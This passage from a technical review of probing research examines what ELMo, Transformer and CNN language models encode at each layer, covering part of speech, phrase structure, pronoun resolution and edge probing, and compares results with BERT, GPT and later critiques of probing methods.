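| Transformer | 6 | 40.7 | 38 | 18 | 12 |
| Gated CNN | 16 | 44.5 | 67 | 18 | 9 |

The times are for the contextual layers on one 20-word sentence. The Transformer and the CNN (convolutional neural network) were four to five times as fast as the two-layer LSTM on this sentence. On batches of 64 sentences, they were two to three times as fast. Some of this advantage exists because the LSTM code was less well optimised.

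Peters and colleagues wanted models that predict words about equally well, so that differences between the layers would not just reflect differences in performance. The models match only approximately, and the CNN is clearly the weakest. Convolution is not inherently weaker, since a wider convolutional network by Dauphin and colleagues reached a perplexity of 38.1 on the same corpus, against 39.8 for a comparable LSTM.

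In their first comparison, Peters and colleagues took strong systems for four language tasks and gave each one either GloVe vectors or a scalar mix of the frozen layers of one biLM. One of the tasks, MultiNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Input to the system | MultiNLI (accuracy) | Semantic roles (F1) | Constituency parsing (F1) | Named entities (F1) |
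|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Gated CNN | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

Every biLM beats GloVe on every task, and an LSTM biLM always scores highest, though often by a small margin. So all three designs learn something useful from predicting words. The scores are weak evidence of what they learn, because the system for each task has its own LSTM layers and can work out much of the context without a biLM. The parser, for example, already reaches 91.8 with only GloVe vectors.

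### Word form at layer 0

Peters and colleagues used word analogies to find out what layer 0 contains. In a syntactic analogy, the task is to find the word that relates to "goat" as "birds" relates to "bird". In a semantic one, it is to find the word that relates to "Oslo" as "Greece" relates to "Athens". The usual method needs no trained classifier. For the first example, it subtracts the vector for "bird" from the vector for "birds" and adds the vector for "goat". The word nearest to the result should be "goats".

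For comparison, they built vectors from spelling alone. A fixed rule, called a hash, assigned every sequence of one to three letters in a word to one of 300 positions. These vectors contain no information about how people use the word.

| Vectors | Syntactic items (%) | Semantic items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Hash of letter sequences | 72.3 | 0.5 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 74.2 | 11.5 |
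| Transformer | 87.1 | 48.8 |
| Gated CNN | 83.6 | 26.3 |

The hash shows that spelling is enough for most of the syntactic items. "Birds" and "goats" both add an "s" to the singular, so a high score on these items is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge. Layer 0 of the LSTM does poorly on the semantic items, where spelling is almost useless. Peters and colleagues conclude that layer 0 of a biLM encodes morphology "with little semantics".

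That description is fair for the LSTM but fits the Transformer poorly. Accuracy on the semantic items is nearly half with the Transformer's layer 0, compared with 0.5% for the hash and 79.2% for GloVe, which was trained far more directly on which words occur together. The scalar mix for MultiNLI and named entities also gave large weights to the Transformer's layer 0 and first contextual layer, which would be odd for MultiNLI if layer 0 held only word form.

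The four-layer LSTM's simpler character encoder, rather than recurrence, could also explain its low score. To save training time, Peters and colleagues gave this model an encoder that reduces the 2,048 filter outputs to 512 numbers before the highway layers instead of after them. This leaves about 2 million parameters below the contextual layers, compared with about 18 million in the other three models (see the table of models). The two-layer LSTM has the full character encoder but no analogy score, so it is unclear how much meaning layer 0 of the original ELMo contains.

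The Transformer and the CNN share the same character encoder, so the gap between 48.8 and 26.3 must come from something else, perhaps from how training with different upper layers shaped layer 0. The amount of word meaning in layer 0 varies a lot between these networks. Layer 0 can encode the link between Oslo and Norway because that link belongs to the word itself and doesn't depend on the sentence. Choosing between the senses of "play" tests a different kind of meaning.

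### Parts of speech and phrases

Peters and colleagues trained linear probes on each contextual layer, using the Penn Treebank. The first task was to predict parts of speech. The best layer scored 97.4% in both the four-layer LSTM and the Transformer, and 97.2% in the CNN, compared with 88.6% for GloVe vectors.

The second probe predicts phrases, which requires a vector for a span of several words. If $a$ is the vector of the span's first word at some layer and $b$ the vector of its last word, they joined four pieces:

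$$\mathrm{span}(a,b)=[\,a;\ b;\ a\odot b;\ a-b\,]$$

These are the vectors of the first and last words, their element-by-element product and their difference, 4,096 numbers in all. The words in the middle of the span contribute only by influencing the vectors of the first and last words. The idea came from comparing the vectors of the words in a sentence, which tend to change abruptly at the edge of a phrase. When Peters and colleagues plotted 3,000 labelled phrases in two dimensions, using vectors from the first layer of the four-layer LSTM, phrases of the same type formed clusters.

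A linear classifier then labels every possible span of a sentence (210 spans for a 20-word sentence) as a type of constituent or none. Because it labels each span independently, some of the predicted constituents will overlap in ways that no tree allows, so a final step selects a compatible set that forms a valid tree. The best layer of each network reaches an F1 of 80.8 for the LSTM, 79.2 for the Transformer and 78.6 for the CNN, while the same method with GloVe vectors gets 18.1.

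A parser this simple could not do this well unless the vectors already made phrase boundaries easy to detect. But the comparison with GloVe exaggerates what the networks learned. GloVe vectors don't depend on context, so the classifier has no information about the words between or around the two ends of a span. An encoder with random weights would mix in some of that context without any training. The experiment doesn't include one, so we don't know how much of the 60-point gap comes from training.

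### Finding what a pronoun refers to

The evidence that the upper layers encode meaning comes from pronouns. Peters and colleagues reasoned that a pronoun and the noun it stands for should have similar vectors, since one can often replace the other. If so, one should be able to find the noun by vector similarity alone, without training a probe.

They took 904 sentences from OntoNotes, a collection of texts with coreference labels. Each contained one of seven pronouns (he, him, she, her, it, them or they) and its antecedent, the expression it refers back to. Consider an invented example, "The committee rejected the plan because it had no money". For each layer, the procedure is as follows:

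1. Take the vector for "it".
2. Find the smallest constituent of more than one word that contains the pronoun, here "it had no money". Average the vectors of its words and subtract the average from the vector for "it".
3. List the nouns that come before the pronoun and match it in number, here "committee" and "plan".
4. Choose the noun whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the adjusted vector, meaning the smallest angle between the two. The answer is right if this noun is the head word of the antecedent.

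The subtraction corrects for the similarity between vectors of words in the same phrase, which would otherwise mask the resemblance between a pronoun and a distant noun. It improved the scores, but it makes the procedure depend on a parse tree from outside the network.

Always choosing the closest earlier noun of the right number is correct 41% of the time, and choosing the first such noun in the sentence is correct 47% of the time. A dedicated, fully trained coreference system found the head word in 64% of cases. The best layers of the biLMs fell in between, at 52.0% (LSTM), 56.7% (Transformer) and 52.4% (CNN).

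Without the requirement that the noun match in number, the two simple rules lose 12 to 14 points, but the biLMs lose only 2 to 3. This result is more impressive than the totals. The similarity between the biLM vectors evidently reflects number already, so the explicit rule adds little. Still, number agreement is grammatical, and a method can get it right without representing who or what a sentence is about.

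### Where each score peaks

The next table shows the results of the three tests for every layer of the four-layer LSTM and the Transformer, and for selected layers of the CNN.

| Network and layer | Part of speech (%) | Parsing (F1) | Pronouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM 1 | **97.36** | **80.8** | 46.5 |
| LSTM 2 | 97.16 | 76.8 | 46.0 |
| LSTM 3 | 96.90 | 75.8 | 48.8 |
| LSTM 4 | 96.58 | 76.5 | **52.0** |
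| Transformer 1 | 97.30 | 75.8 | 47.8 |
| Transformer 2 | **97.35** | 77.3 | 52.9 |
| Transformer 3 | 97.25 | 78.5 | 55.7 |
| Transformer 4 | 97.15 | **79.2** | **56.7** |
| Transformer 5 | 96.90 | 77.7 | 54.7 |
| Transformer 6 | 96.82 | 76.1 | 51.5 |
| CNN 1 | 97.09 | 67.4 | 41.5 |
| CNN 3 | **97.19** | 73.3 | 44.2 |
| CNN 6 | 97.09 | 77.4 | 48.5 |
| CNN 9 | 97.00 | **78.6** | 51.7 |
| CNN 12 | 96.97 | 77.4 | **52.4** |
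| CNN 16 | 96.43 | 75.7 | 51.6 |

Peters and colleagues report that in all three networks, the best layer for parsing is "at or above" the best layer for parts of speech, and at or below the best one for pronouns. This wording allows ties, and two of the networks have them. In the LSTM, parts of speech and parsing both peak at layer 1, while in the Transformer, parsing and pronouns both peak at layer 4. Only the CNN has three separate peaks in the expected order, and it is also the only one whose design forces lower layers to be local.

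Some of the peaks are also too shallow to locate precisely. On parts of speech, the Transformer's second layer scores 0.05 points higher than its first, a difference of one word in 2,000. In the CNN, the first seven layers are all within 0.11 points of each other. The decline towards the top is more reliable, since it appears in every network and is 0.5 to 0.8 points. In the LSTM, the error rate rises from 2.6% to 3.4%.

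This decline helps to show whether the original ELMo's drop at layer 2 came from that layer's height or from its closeness to the output. In the four-layer LSTM, accuracy falls by 0.2 points from layer 1 to layer 2, although two more layers lie above. ELMo lost 0.5 points at the same height. Closeness to the output therefore seems to account for some of ELMo's drop but not for all of it. (The comparison is loose, because the two sets of scores come from different parts of the treebank. The four-layer language model of Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, moreover, did best at layer 2.)

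The CNN can be used to measure how much context each task needs. Layer 1 covers three words on either side of the current one, which is enough to tag parts of speech within 0.1 points of the network's best score. Parsing at layer 1 is 11 points below its peak, which comes at layer 9, where the window covers 27 words on either side. For pronouns, layer 1 does no better than choosing the closest noun, probably because the antecedent often lies outside the window. Pronoun performance peaks at layer 12, which covers 36 words on either side.

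One might conclude that the upper layers only add range, a possibility that also came up with the translation encoders. The Transformer is a reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Its first layer can already draw on any earlier word, yet pronoun accuracy climbs by nearly nine points from layer 1 to layer 4. Access to the right word is evidently not enough, and the network needs several rounds of computation to make use of it. (It remains possible that the lower layers learn to concentrate on nearby words even though nothing makes them do so.)

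The same reasoning may explain why the LSTM parses best at layer 1. Gehring and colleagues note that a recurrent network applies a separate operation for every word it passes, so a word at the start of a sentence goes through many operations within one layer. An LSTM's first layer therefore performs a long sequence of computations, while the Transformer's performs a single round. If this explanation is right, the depth at which phrase structure appears depends on how much a network can compute per layer, and comparing layer numbers across architectures is not very informative.

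The networks also differ in how they spread information across layers. The Transformer's parsing score rises from 79.2 with its best single layer to 82.8 with a scalar mix of all its layers, the highest score of any model. Mixing raises the LSTM's score by 0.1 points and doesn't improve the CNN's. So the Transformer's layers complement one another for this task, and the score from its best single layer understates how much phrase structure the network holds.

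### How much the pronoun test can support

In this study, only the pronoun test supports the claim that upper layers represent meaning, as there is no test of word sense for the new architectures. With 904 sentences, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the LSTM's rise from 46.5% to 52.0%, about 50 sentences, is probably real. The differences between the CNN's upper layers are too small to interpret, since layers 11, 12 and 15 are within half a point of each other, or about four sentences.

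A larger study suggests that raw similarity is a poor way to test whether a model links pronouns to their antecedents. Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, call the earlier test "limited" and extend it to about 45,000 pronouns, with antecedents anywhere in the previous 60 words. They used a newer LSTM and Transformer, both trained on the same Wikipedia text. Choosing the word most similar to the pronoun was correct 41.7% of the time for the LSTM and 48.5% for the Transformer. Both models did worse than a baseline of choosing an earlier occurrence of the same pronoun, which was correct 61.3% of the time.

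A small trained probe raised the scores to 64.8% and 75.9%, so the vectors contained much more information about reference than their raw similarity showed. In the earlier Transformer biLM, pronoun accuracy fell from 56.7% at layer 4 to 51.5% at layer 6, but layer 6 may still have contained the information in a form that cosine similarity doesn't detect. Sorodoc and colleagues probed only the last layer of each model, so their results don't show how well a trained probe would do on lower layers.

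Sorodoc and colleagues also separated grammar from reference. When the Transformer probe linked a singular pronoun to a noun phrase, the noun phrase was singular 98.7% of the time. But the probe's overall accuracy fell from 81.8% when all the other pronouns nearby referred to the same entity to 49.1% when the same pronoun was also used nearby for a different entity, as with two different people called "he". That is still well above the 20.3% baseline for such cases, so the models do distinguish entities to some extent. They are much better at agreement, though, and a test based on pronouns measures both abilities together, so the rise in the upper layers of the biLMs could come from either.

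### What the architectures share

The best-supported pattern across all three designs is that part-of-speech information is easiest to read in the lower layers and slightly harder to read towards the top, while pronoun accuracy is low in the first layer and highest at least two-thirds of the way up. These tendencies therefore don't require recurrence. The position of phrase structure varies more: it peaks in the LSTM's first contextual layer but more than halfway up the other two networks. The claim that meaning is absent from layer 0 doesn't extend to the Transformer.

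Even these similarities come from one trained network per design. In the translation encoders described in the previous section, the peaks moved with the target language, and retraining with different random starting weights might move some of these peaks as well. The networks also differ in depth, with 4, 6 and 16 layers. A six-layer LSTM and a six-layer CNN would have made it possible to separate the effects of depth and architecture.

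Later work compares other kinds of network, but tests for different information. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) studied 21 language models. Some were state-space models, a newer family that compresses earlier text into a running state, as an LSTM does. A linear probe predicted where in a long prompt the answer to a question appeared. Its accuracy peaked below the output layer in every model on both tasks, usually between one-third and two-thirds of the way up. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports experiments that block the flow of information between words in Mamba, a state-space model. They indicate that facts gain prominence at specific layers, much as they do in Transformers.

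The architecture had a much bigger effect on how much the probe could recover. When Hoang and colleagues placed the relevant item in the middle of a long list, the probe located it with an average accuracy of 88.2% in Transformers and 40.7% in state-space models.

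## What did edge probing show about syntax and meaning in ELMo?

Most of the layer tests described so far used only two or three tasks each, and their evidence about meaning in language models came only from word senses and pronouns. Tenney and colleagues designed one probe that works for eight tasks and measured how much sentence context helps with each. In ELMo, context helped a great deal with syntax and much less with several tasks that depend on meaning. Because the probe took a scalar mix of all ELMo's layers as input, the study doesn't show which layers encode syntax or meaning.

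### One probe for every task

Edge probing treats every task as labelling an edge, a link between two spans of words in a sentence. A labelled edge is $\{s^{(1)}, s^{(2)}, L\}$, where $s^{(1)}$ and $s^{(2)}$ are the spans and $L$ is a set of zero or more labels from the task's list. A span $[i,j)$ starts at word $i$ and stops just before word $j$, counting from 0. Tasks about a single span, such as part-of-speech tagging, leave out $s^{(2)}$.

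Take semantic role labelling in the sentence "I eat strawberry ice cream". The first span, $[1,2)$, is "eat", and the second, $[2,5)$, is "strawberry ice cream". The correct label is ARG1, the role of whatever undergoes the action. The probe gets there in five steps:

1. The frozen encoder processes the whole sentence, and the scalar mix gives each word a vector $e_i$ of 1,024 numbers.
2. A linear projection reduces each vector to 256 numbers, $e_i^{(k)}=A^{(k)}e_i+b^{(k)}$. Each span $k$ has its own projection, so the probe can extract different information from a verb than from its argument.
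3. Attention pooling turns each span into one vector. The probe computes a score $z_i^{(k)}$ for every word in the span, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and adds up the vectors in those proportions:

$$r^{(k)}=\sum_{i\in s^{(k)}}a_i^{(k)}e_i^{(k)},\qquad a^{(k)}=\mathrm{softmax}(z^{(k)})$$

4. The probe joins the two span vectors and passes the result through a two-layer MLP, which gives $h=\mathrm{MLP}([r^{(1)};r^{(2)}])$.
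5. A sigmoid gives each label $\ell$ its own probability, $P(\ell)=\sigma(Wh+b)_\ell$.

With invented scores of 0.5, 0 and 2 for "strawberry", "ice" and "cream", the pooling weights are 0.16, 0.10 and 0.74, so "cream" contributes most to the vector for the phrase. "Eat" is the only word in its span, so its weight is 1. Training then pushes the probability of ARG1 towards 1 and the probabilities of all other roles towards 0. Separate sigmoids in the last step allow several labels to be true at once, which one of the tasks requires. With a softmax, raising the probability of one label would lower the others.

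The probe never receives the vector for "I", so information about the rest of the sentence can reach it only through the vectors for "eat" and "strawberry ice cream". In this sentence it hardly needs that information, because ice cream is something people eat. The lexical baseline measures how often guesses from the words alone are correct.

Tenney and colleagues intended the probe to have limited power, but it is much larger than the linear probes of the earlier studies. Its two projections alone have about 525,000 trainable parameters. The baseline has the same capacity, so the comparison is still fair.

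### The eight tasks

The tasks are part-of-speech tagging, constituent labelling, dependency labelling, named entity labelling, semantic role labelling, coreference, semantic proto-role labelling and relation classification. Coreference and proto-role labelling have two datasets each, so there are ten datasets in all.

Proto-roles replace a single role label with a list of yes-or-no properties. *Neural-Davidsonian Semantic Proto-role Labeling* (Rudinger, Teichert and colleagues, 2018) illustrates them with "The cat ate the rat". The cat caused the event and chose to take part in it, while the rat did neither. Both were aware of the event, but only the cat existed afterwards. The two datasets are SPR1, which consists of news text, and SPR2, which consists of web text.

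In relation classification, the probe predicts the real-world relation between two things. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", for example, the relation between the pressure and the burst is cause-effect.

The second coreference dataset contains Winograd schemas, sentences with a grammatically ambiguous pronoun that readers can resolve only from the meaning. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", "they" could grammatically refer to the characters or the audiences.

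In every task, the probe receives the correct spans from the human annotation and only has to label them. A practical parser must first find the phrases, so its score would combine errors in finding them with errors in labeling them. Supplying the spans isolates the labeling and allows a single metric, F1, for all the tasks. However, the scores cannot be compared with those of complete systems, and they do not show whether the vectors mark where a phrase begins and ends. The span classifier of Peters and colleagues did have to work out those boundaries.

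### What context adds

| Task | Layer 0 only (F1) | Full ELMo (F1) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 |
| Named entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 |
| Semantic roles, core | 73.6 | 92.6 | 19.0 |
| Semantic roles, non-core | 75.4 | 84.1 | 8.8 |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 |
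| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 |
| Coreference, Winograd | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 |

(Some gains differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two scores because of rounding.)

The two rows for semantic roles make the best comparison because they come from the same texts and have nearly the same baseline. Core roles, such as the eater and the thing eaten, follow syntax closely, because the subject of an active verb is usually the one who acts. Non-core roles express such things as purpose, cause or negation. Context adds 19.0 points for core roles but only 8.8 for non-core roles. Part of this difference may come from the labels, since the 21 non-core labels share 170,000 training examples, while the 6 core labels share 411,000.

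Proto-roles concern the same verbs and arguments as core roles, but describe properties such as awareness or change instead of a position in the clause. ELMo gains 4.7 points on SPR1 and 1.0 on SPR2. The 95% confidence interval for each score is about one point either way, so the gain on SPR2 is barely distinguishable from zero.

On Winograd schemas, the full ELMo scores slightly below layer 0, but the difference is not meaningful given an interval of three points either way. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The probe had only about 1,800 training pairs, perhaps too few to learn how to use the information in the vectors. Winograd schemas are also not simply a harder version of ordinary coreference. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada, 2024) found that prompted language models do well on Winograd schemas but relatively poorly on some pronouns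 in OntoNotes that most people would consider easier.

Relation classification has the largest gain in the table, 22 points, which looks like an exception because the task is supposed to require reasoning about meaning. Tenney and colleagues suspected that a keyword often reveals the relation, as "caused" does in the example about the burst, so they gave the layer-0 probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence (a "bag of words") as an extra input. That closed more than 70% of the gap to the full ELMo, so at most 7 of the 22 points need anything more than knowing which words occur in the sentence. Layer 0 does badly on this task because the keyword usually lies outside the two spans, and a contextual vector only has to carry information about it into them.

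### CoVe, GPT and BERT

Tenney and colleagues ran the same tests on CoVe, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT. CoVe is the translation encoder from the ELMo paper's tests. GPT and BERT are both Transformers, but GPT predicts each word from the words before it, while BERT fills in hidden words using the context on both sides.

Averaged over the ten datasets, ELMo scores 84.4 and CoVe 78.1. Their layer-0 baselines already differ by the same 6.3 points, and context adds almost the same amount, 9.1 points in ELMo and 9.0 in CoVe. ELMo's advantage thus seems to come from better word vectors rather than from its training as a language model. Its vectors may be better because ELMo builds them from letters and so handles word endings well.

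GPT scored 84.4, the same as ELMo, when the probe used a scalar mix of GPT's layers. A copy of GPT trained on ELMo's news corpus instead of a collection of books scored only 0.15 points higher, so the choice of training text explains little of GPT's performance. In GPT and CoVe, as in ELMo, context helped more with syntax than with most of the semantic tasks.

BERT's larger version averages 87.3. Compared with ELMo, it gains only 0.2 points on part of speech and about 1 point on each proto-role dataset, but 7.4 points on OntoNotes coreference, which removes over 40% of ELMo's errors. Evidently a better encoder can improve greatly on one "semantic" task while hardly changing on another. BERT's larger version averages 61.4 on Winograd schemas, though single runs ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s.

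### Can one compare gains across tasks?

A gain depends on how much room the baseline leaves. Layer 0 already scores 90.4 on part of speech, so context can add at most 9.6 points there. On relations it could add 44. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little without a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The distance between the two is the headroom, and the useful quantity is the share of it that the representation recovers:

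$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Layer 0 is a natural baseline for ELMo, but an upper limit is harder to choose. A perfect score of 100 is the simplest choice, though ambiguous sentences and annotation errors make it unattainable. Another option is the best score that any system has reached with the same spans. For most tasks that score comes from BERT, but for proto-roles it comes from the systems in *An Argument-Marker Model for Syntax-Agnostic Proto-Role Labeling* by Opitz and Frank (2019), the best of which combine 50 networks.

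| Task | Gain | Share of headroom, ceiling 100 | Best score | Share of headroom, ceiling at best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 6.3 | 66% | 97.0 | 95% |
| Dependencies | 13.6 | 69% | 95.4 | 91% |
| Semantic roles, core | 19.0 | 72% | 94.6 | 90% |
| Constituents | 15.4 | 50% | 87.0 | 86% |
| Relations | 22.1 | 50% | 82.4 | 83% |
| Named entities | 3.5 | 44% | 96.5 | 78% |
| Semantic roles, non-core | 8.8 | 36% | 86.9 | 77% |
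| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 4.7 | 24% | 86.8 | 70% |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | 8.7 | 35% | 91.4 | 54% |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 1.0 | 6% | 84.9 | 36% |

The order changes a good deal. Part of speech has one of the smaller raw gains but one of the largest shares of the headroom by either measure. Syntax and the core roles still rank highest by both measures, so the main finding holds, but its size depends heavily on the ceiling. With the best known score as the ceiling, ELMo recovers 90% of the headroom for core roles and 77% for non-core roles, a much smaller contrast than between the raw gains of 19.0 and 8.8 points.

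This second measure probably overstates the share for the semantic tasks. As Garg points out, a ceiling that is too low inflates the share, and the best systems of 2019 were presumably further from the true ceiling on hard tasks than on part-of-speech tagging. The true share is probably somewhere between the values in the two columns.

SPR2 is an especially poor test of meaning. Opitz and Frank got a score of 65.0 just by giving each property its more common value. For "existed during the event", which is almost always true, that rule scores 98.0. The dataset has fewer than 5,000 training examples, and its labels average the ratings of two people out of a pool of 50, which they suspect makes the labels less reliable. Adding BERT's vectors raised their ensemble's score by 3.2 points on SPR1, where a single annotator did all the work, but by only 0.9 on SPR2. ELMo's gain of 1.0 may therefore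 reflect the dataset as much as the encoder. (Their version of SPR2 has 14 properties and the edge-probing version has 20 labels, so the comparison is approximate.)

Strong lexical priors cause a related problem. If most test words also occur in the training data, a probe can do well by memorising their labels, and harder cases have little effect on the score. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, estimated that exact memorisation could solve 98% of test items for part of speech, 71% for entities and 45% for constituents, but only 7% for SPR2 and 3% for relations. The part-of-speech figure must include words with more than one possible tag, because layer 0 would otherwise score well above 90.4, but the contrast between tasks is still plausible.

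They then removed these items and compared BERT with a copy whose weights were all random. On the remaining part-of-speech items, a linear probe scored 81.6% with BERT and 17.4% with the random copy. For entities, the scores were 88.0% and 35.8%. On tasks with strong priors, scores on the full test set can therefore hide most of what training contributes. ELMo's small gains on parts of speech and entities probably understate what its contextual layers encode.

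In *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, Wu, Peng and Smith (2020) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on Wall Street Journal text annotated in two ways. One annotation links words by syntax. The other links them by who does what to whom and skips words without content, such as the "to" of an infinitive. For each, they compared a linear probe on the frozen encoder with a full parser that could also adjust the encoder, using the parser's score as a ceiling. The probe fell 14.2% short of the parser on syntax (81.7 against 95.2) and 24.9% short on semantics (70.7 against 94.2). The two ceilings are almost equal, so they can't explain the larger gap on semantics. The experiment has no lexical baseline, but it supports the view that training on text makes syntax easier to extract than meaning.

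### How far away is the useful context?

A word's context includes both nearby and distant words. To separate their effects, Tenney and colleagues gave the layer-0 probe a small convolutional layer to combine each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Averaged over the tasks, this probe closed 72% of the gap between layer 0 and the full ELMo with one neighbour on each side, and 79% with two.

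A window of two words on each side was enough to match ELMo on constituents. It also captured 80% to 90% of ELMo's performance on dependencies, parts of speech and core roles. It fell further behind on coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles. ELMo's gains on these more semantic tasks are small, but they depend more on distant words.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's result in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (2020) makes the window's success more troubling. They trained a probe to predict a word's neighbours from the word's own ELMo vector, choosing among 8,282 words. The table gives the probe's accuracy.

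| ELMo layer | The word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two words away | Three words away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 81.5% | 43.9% | 43.7% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 34.9% | 33.7% | 15.9% | 10.1% |

The vectors therefore contain a fairly exact record of the adjacent words. Kunz and Kuhlmann propose a "context-only hypothesis": a probe may succeed just by using the identities of the neighbouring words, even if the encoder has captured no linguistic structure. They argue that neither a lexical baseline (layer 0) nor a random encoder can rule this out. Layer 0 has no record of the neighbours, and a random encoder may have a worse record of them than the trained encoder does.

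The window probe tests their hypothesis better because it receives the nearest neighbours' vectors intact. Where it matches ELMo, as on constituents, the score gives no reason to think that ELMo has computed anything beyond local context. The score doesn't prove that ELMo hasn't, either, because the probe's convolutional layer learns from labelled examples how to combine neighbouring words, while ELMo learned to do so without labels.

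The best evidence that ELMo's vectors record more than a word's neighbours comes from dependencies between distant words. Tenney and colleagues sorted dependencies by the number of words between the two linked words. The window probes lost accuracy quickly as this distance grew, and so did an encoder with random weights. With the full ELMo, F1 was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words. At that distance, a window of two words around each end misses at least four of the words in between, and ELMo's vectors evidently supply useful information that the window lacks.

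### Training or architecture?

To see how much of the gain comes from the architecture alone, Tenney and colleagues ran the same tests on the random encoder introduced earlier, with its random orthonormal matrices above layer 0. A square orthonormal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so it scrambles the information but doesn't destroy it. This encoder did clearly better than layer 0, but training accounted for over 70% of the full ELMo's gain overall. (The strength of untrained encoders also depends on how much data the probe gets.)

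That figure is compatible with the window's 72%, because they measure the separate effects of training and neighbouring words. Most of the useful information comes from nearby words, and training puts it into a form that the probe can use more easily than a random mixture.

The overall figure also hides large differences between tasks. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated seven of the tests on each layer of ELMo separately, with a similar probe and the same kind of random encoder. They report accuracy instead of F1:

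| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Random layer 1 | Share of layer 1's gain due to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 95.7 | 32% |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 77.6 | 84% |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 90.3 | 28% |
| Named entities | 92.3 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 93.5 | 56% |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 91.9 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 69% |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 90.7 | 73% |
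| Relations | 55.8 | 75.2 | 77.0 | 69.1 | 31% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For dependencies, layer 1 scores 13.1 points higher than layer 0, but a random layer accounts for 9.4 of those points. For constituents, the random layer accounts for only 1.7 of 10.5 points. On average, training accounts for about half of the gain here, a smaller share than in the original study. The different metric and the use of one layer instead of a mix may explain the smaller share.

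These shares don't depend on whether a task tests syntax or meaning. The gains on constituents and coreference come mostly from training, while about 70% of the gains on dependencies and relations comes from the architecture. For relations this makes sense, because a random encoder can pass a keyword like "caused" to the probe as well as a trained one can. But the large gain on dependencies is one of the main pieces of evidence that ELMo knows syntax. Since much of that gain needs no training of the contextual layers, a large gain from context doesn't by itself show that ELMo learned a lot of syntax.

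### The two contextual layers compared

Voita and Titov also report separate scores for each layer, which the scalar mix does not provide. Layer 1 scores higher than layer 2 on five of the seven tasks. Layer 2 scores higher on relations, by 1.8 points, and on named entities, by 0.3. Gaps as small as 0.3 points are unreliable. In another of their experiments, changing the probe's random seed reversed the order of the two layers on part-of-speech tagging.

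Coreference doesn't fit the usual description of ELMo, in which meaning is represented in a higher layer than syntax. In edge probing, layer 1 scores 0.7 points higher than layer 2 on coreference, whereas in the four-layer LSTM of Peters and colleagues the top layer had the highest pronoun score. Edge probing tests names and nouns as well as pronouns, and two mentions of the same thing often share a word. Layer 1 preserves the identity of the word at its own position better than layer 2 does (81.5% against 72.9% in Kunz and Kuhlmann's test), which may be enough to explain its higher coreference score.

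Word identity could affect the other comparisons too. Suppose a layer encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words. It would score below the lexical baseline, even though it held exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe layer 0 together with the layer under study and subtracting the score for layer 0 alone. A layer then loses nothing by having dropped information that layer 0 already provides. (The problem is milder for the scalar mix, which includes layer 0.)

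They measured the gains in bits, the amount by which a linear probe's uncertainty about the label falls:

| Task | Ordinary subtraction, layer 1 | Ordinary subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

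For parts of speech, the conditional method halves layer 1's lead over layer 2, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Much of the apparent loss of grammar at layer 2 is therefore a loss of information about the word itself. For dependency labels, the lead shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so layer 1 does seem to make more of the syntactic information from context easy to extract.

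## Can a whole parse tree be read from ELMo's vectors?

In edge probing, the classifier received two words that annotators had already linked and only had to name the link. A parser must also find the links, which together must form a tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether ELMo's vectors contain the whole tree in one simple geometric form that works for every sentence. They recovered 77% of the links from ELMo's layer 1, compared with 60% from an untrained LSTM layer. Later experiments on other models suggest that such probes rely partly on word meaning and often miss links between distant words.

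### Tree distance and vector distance

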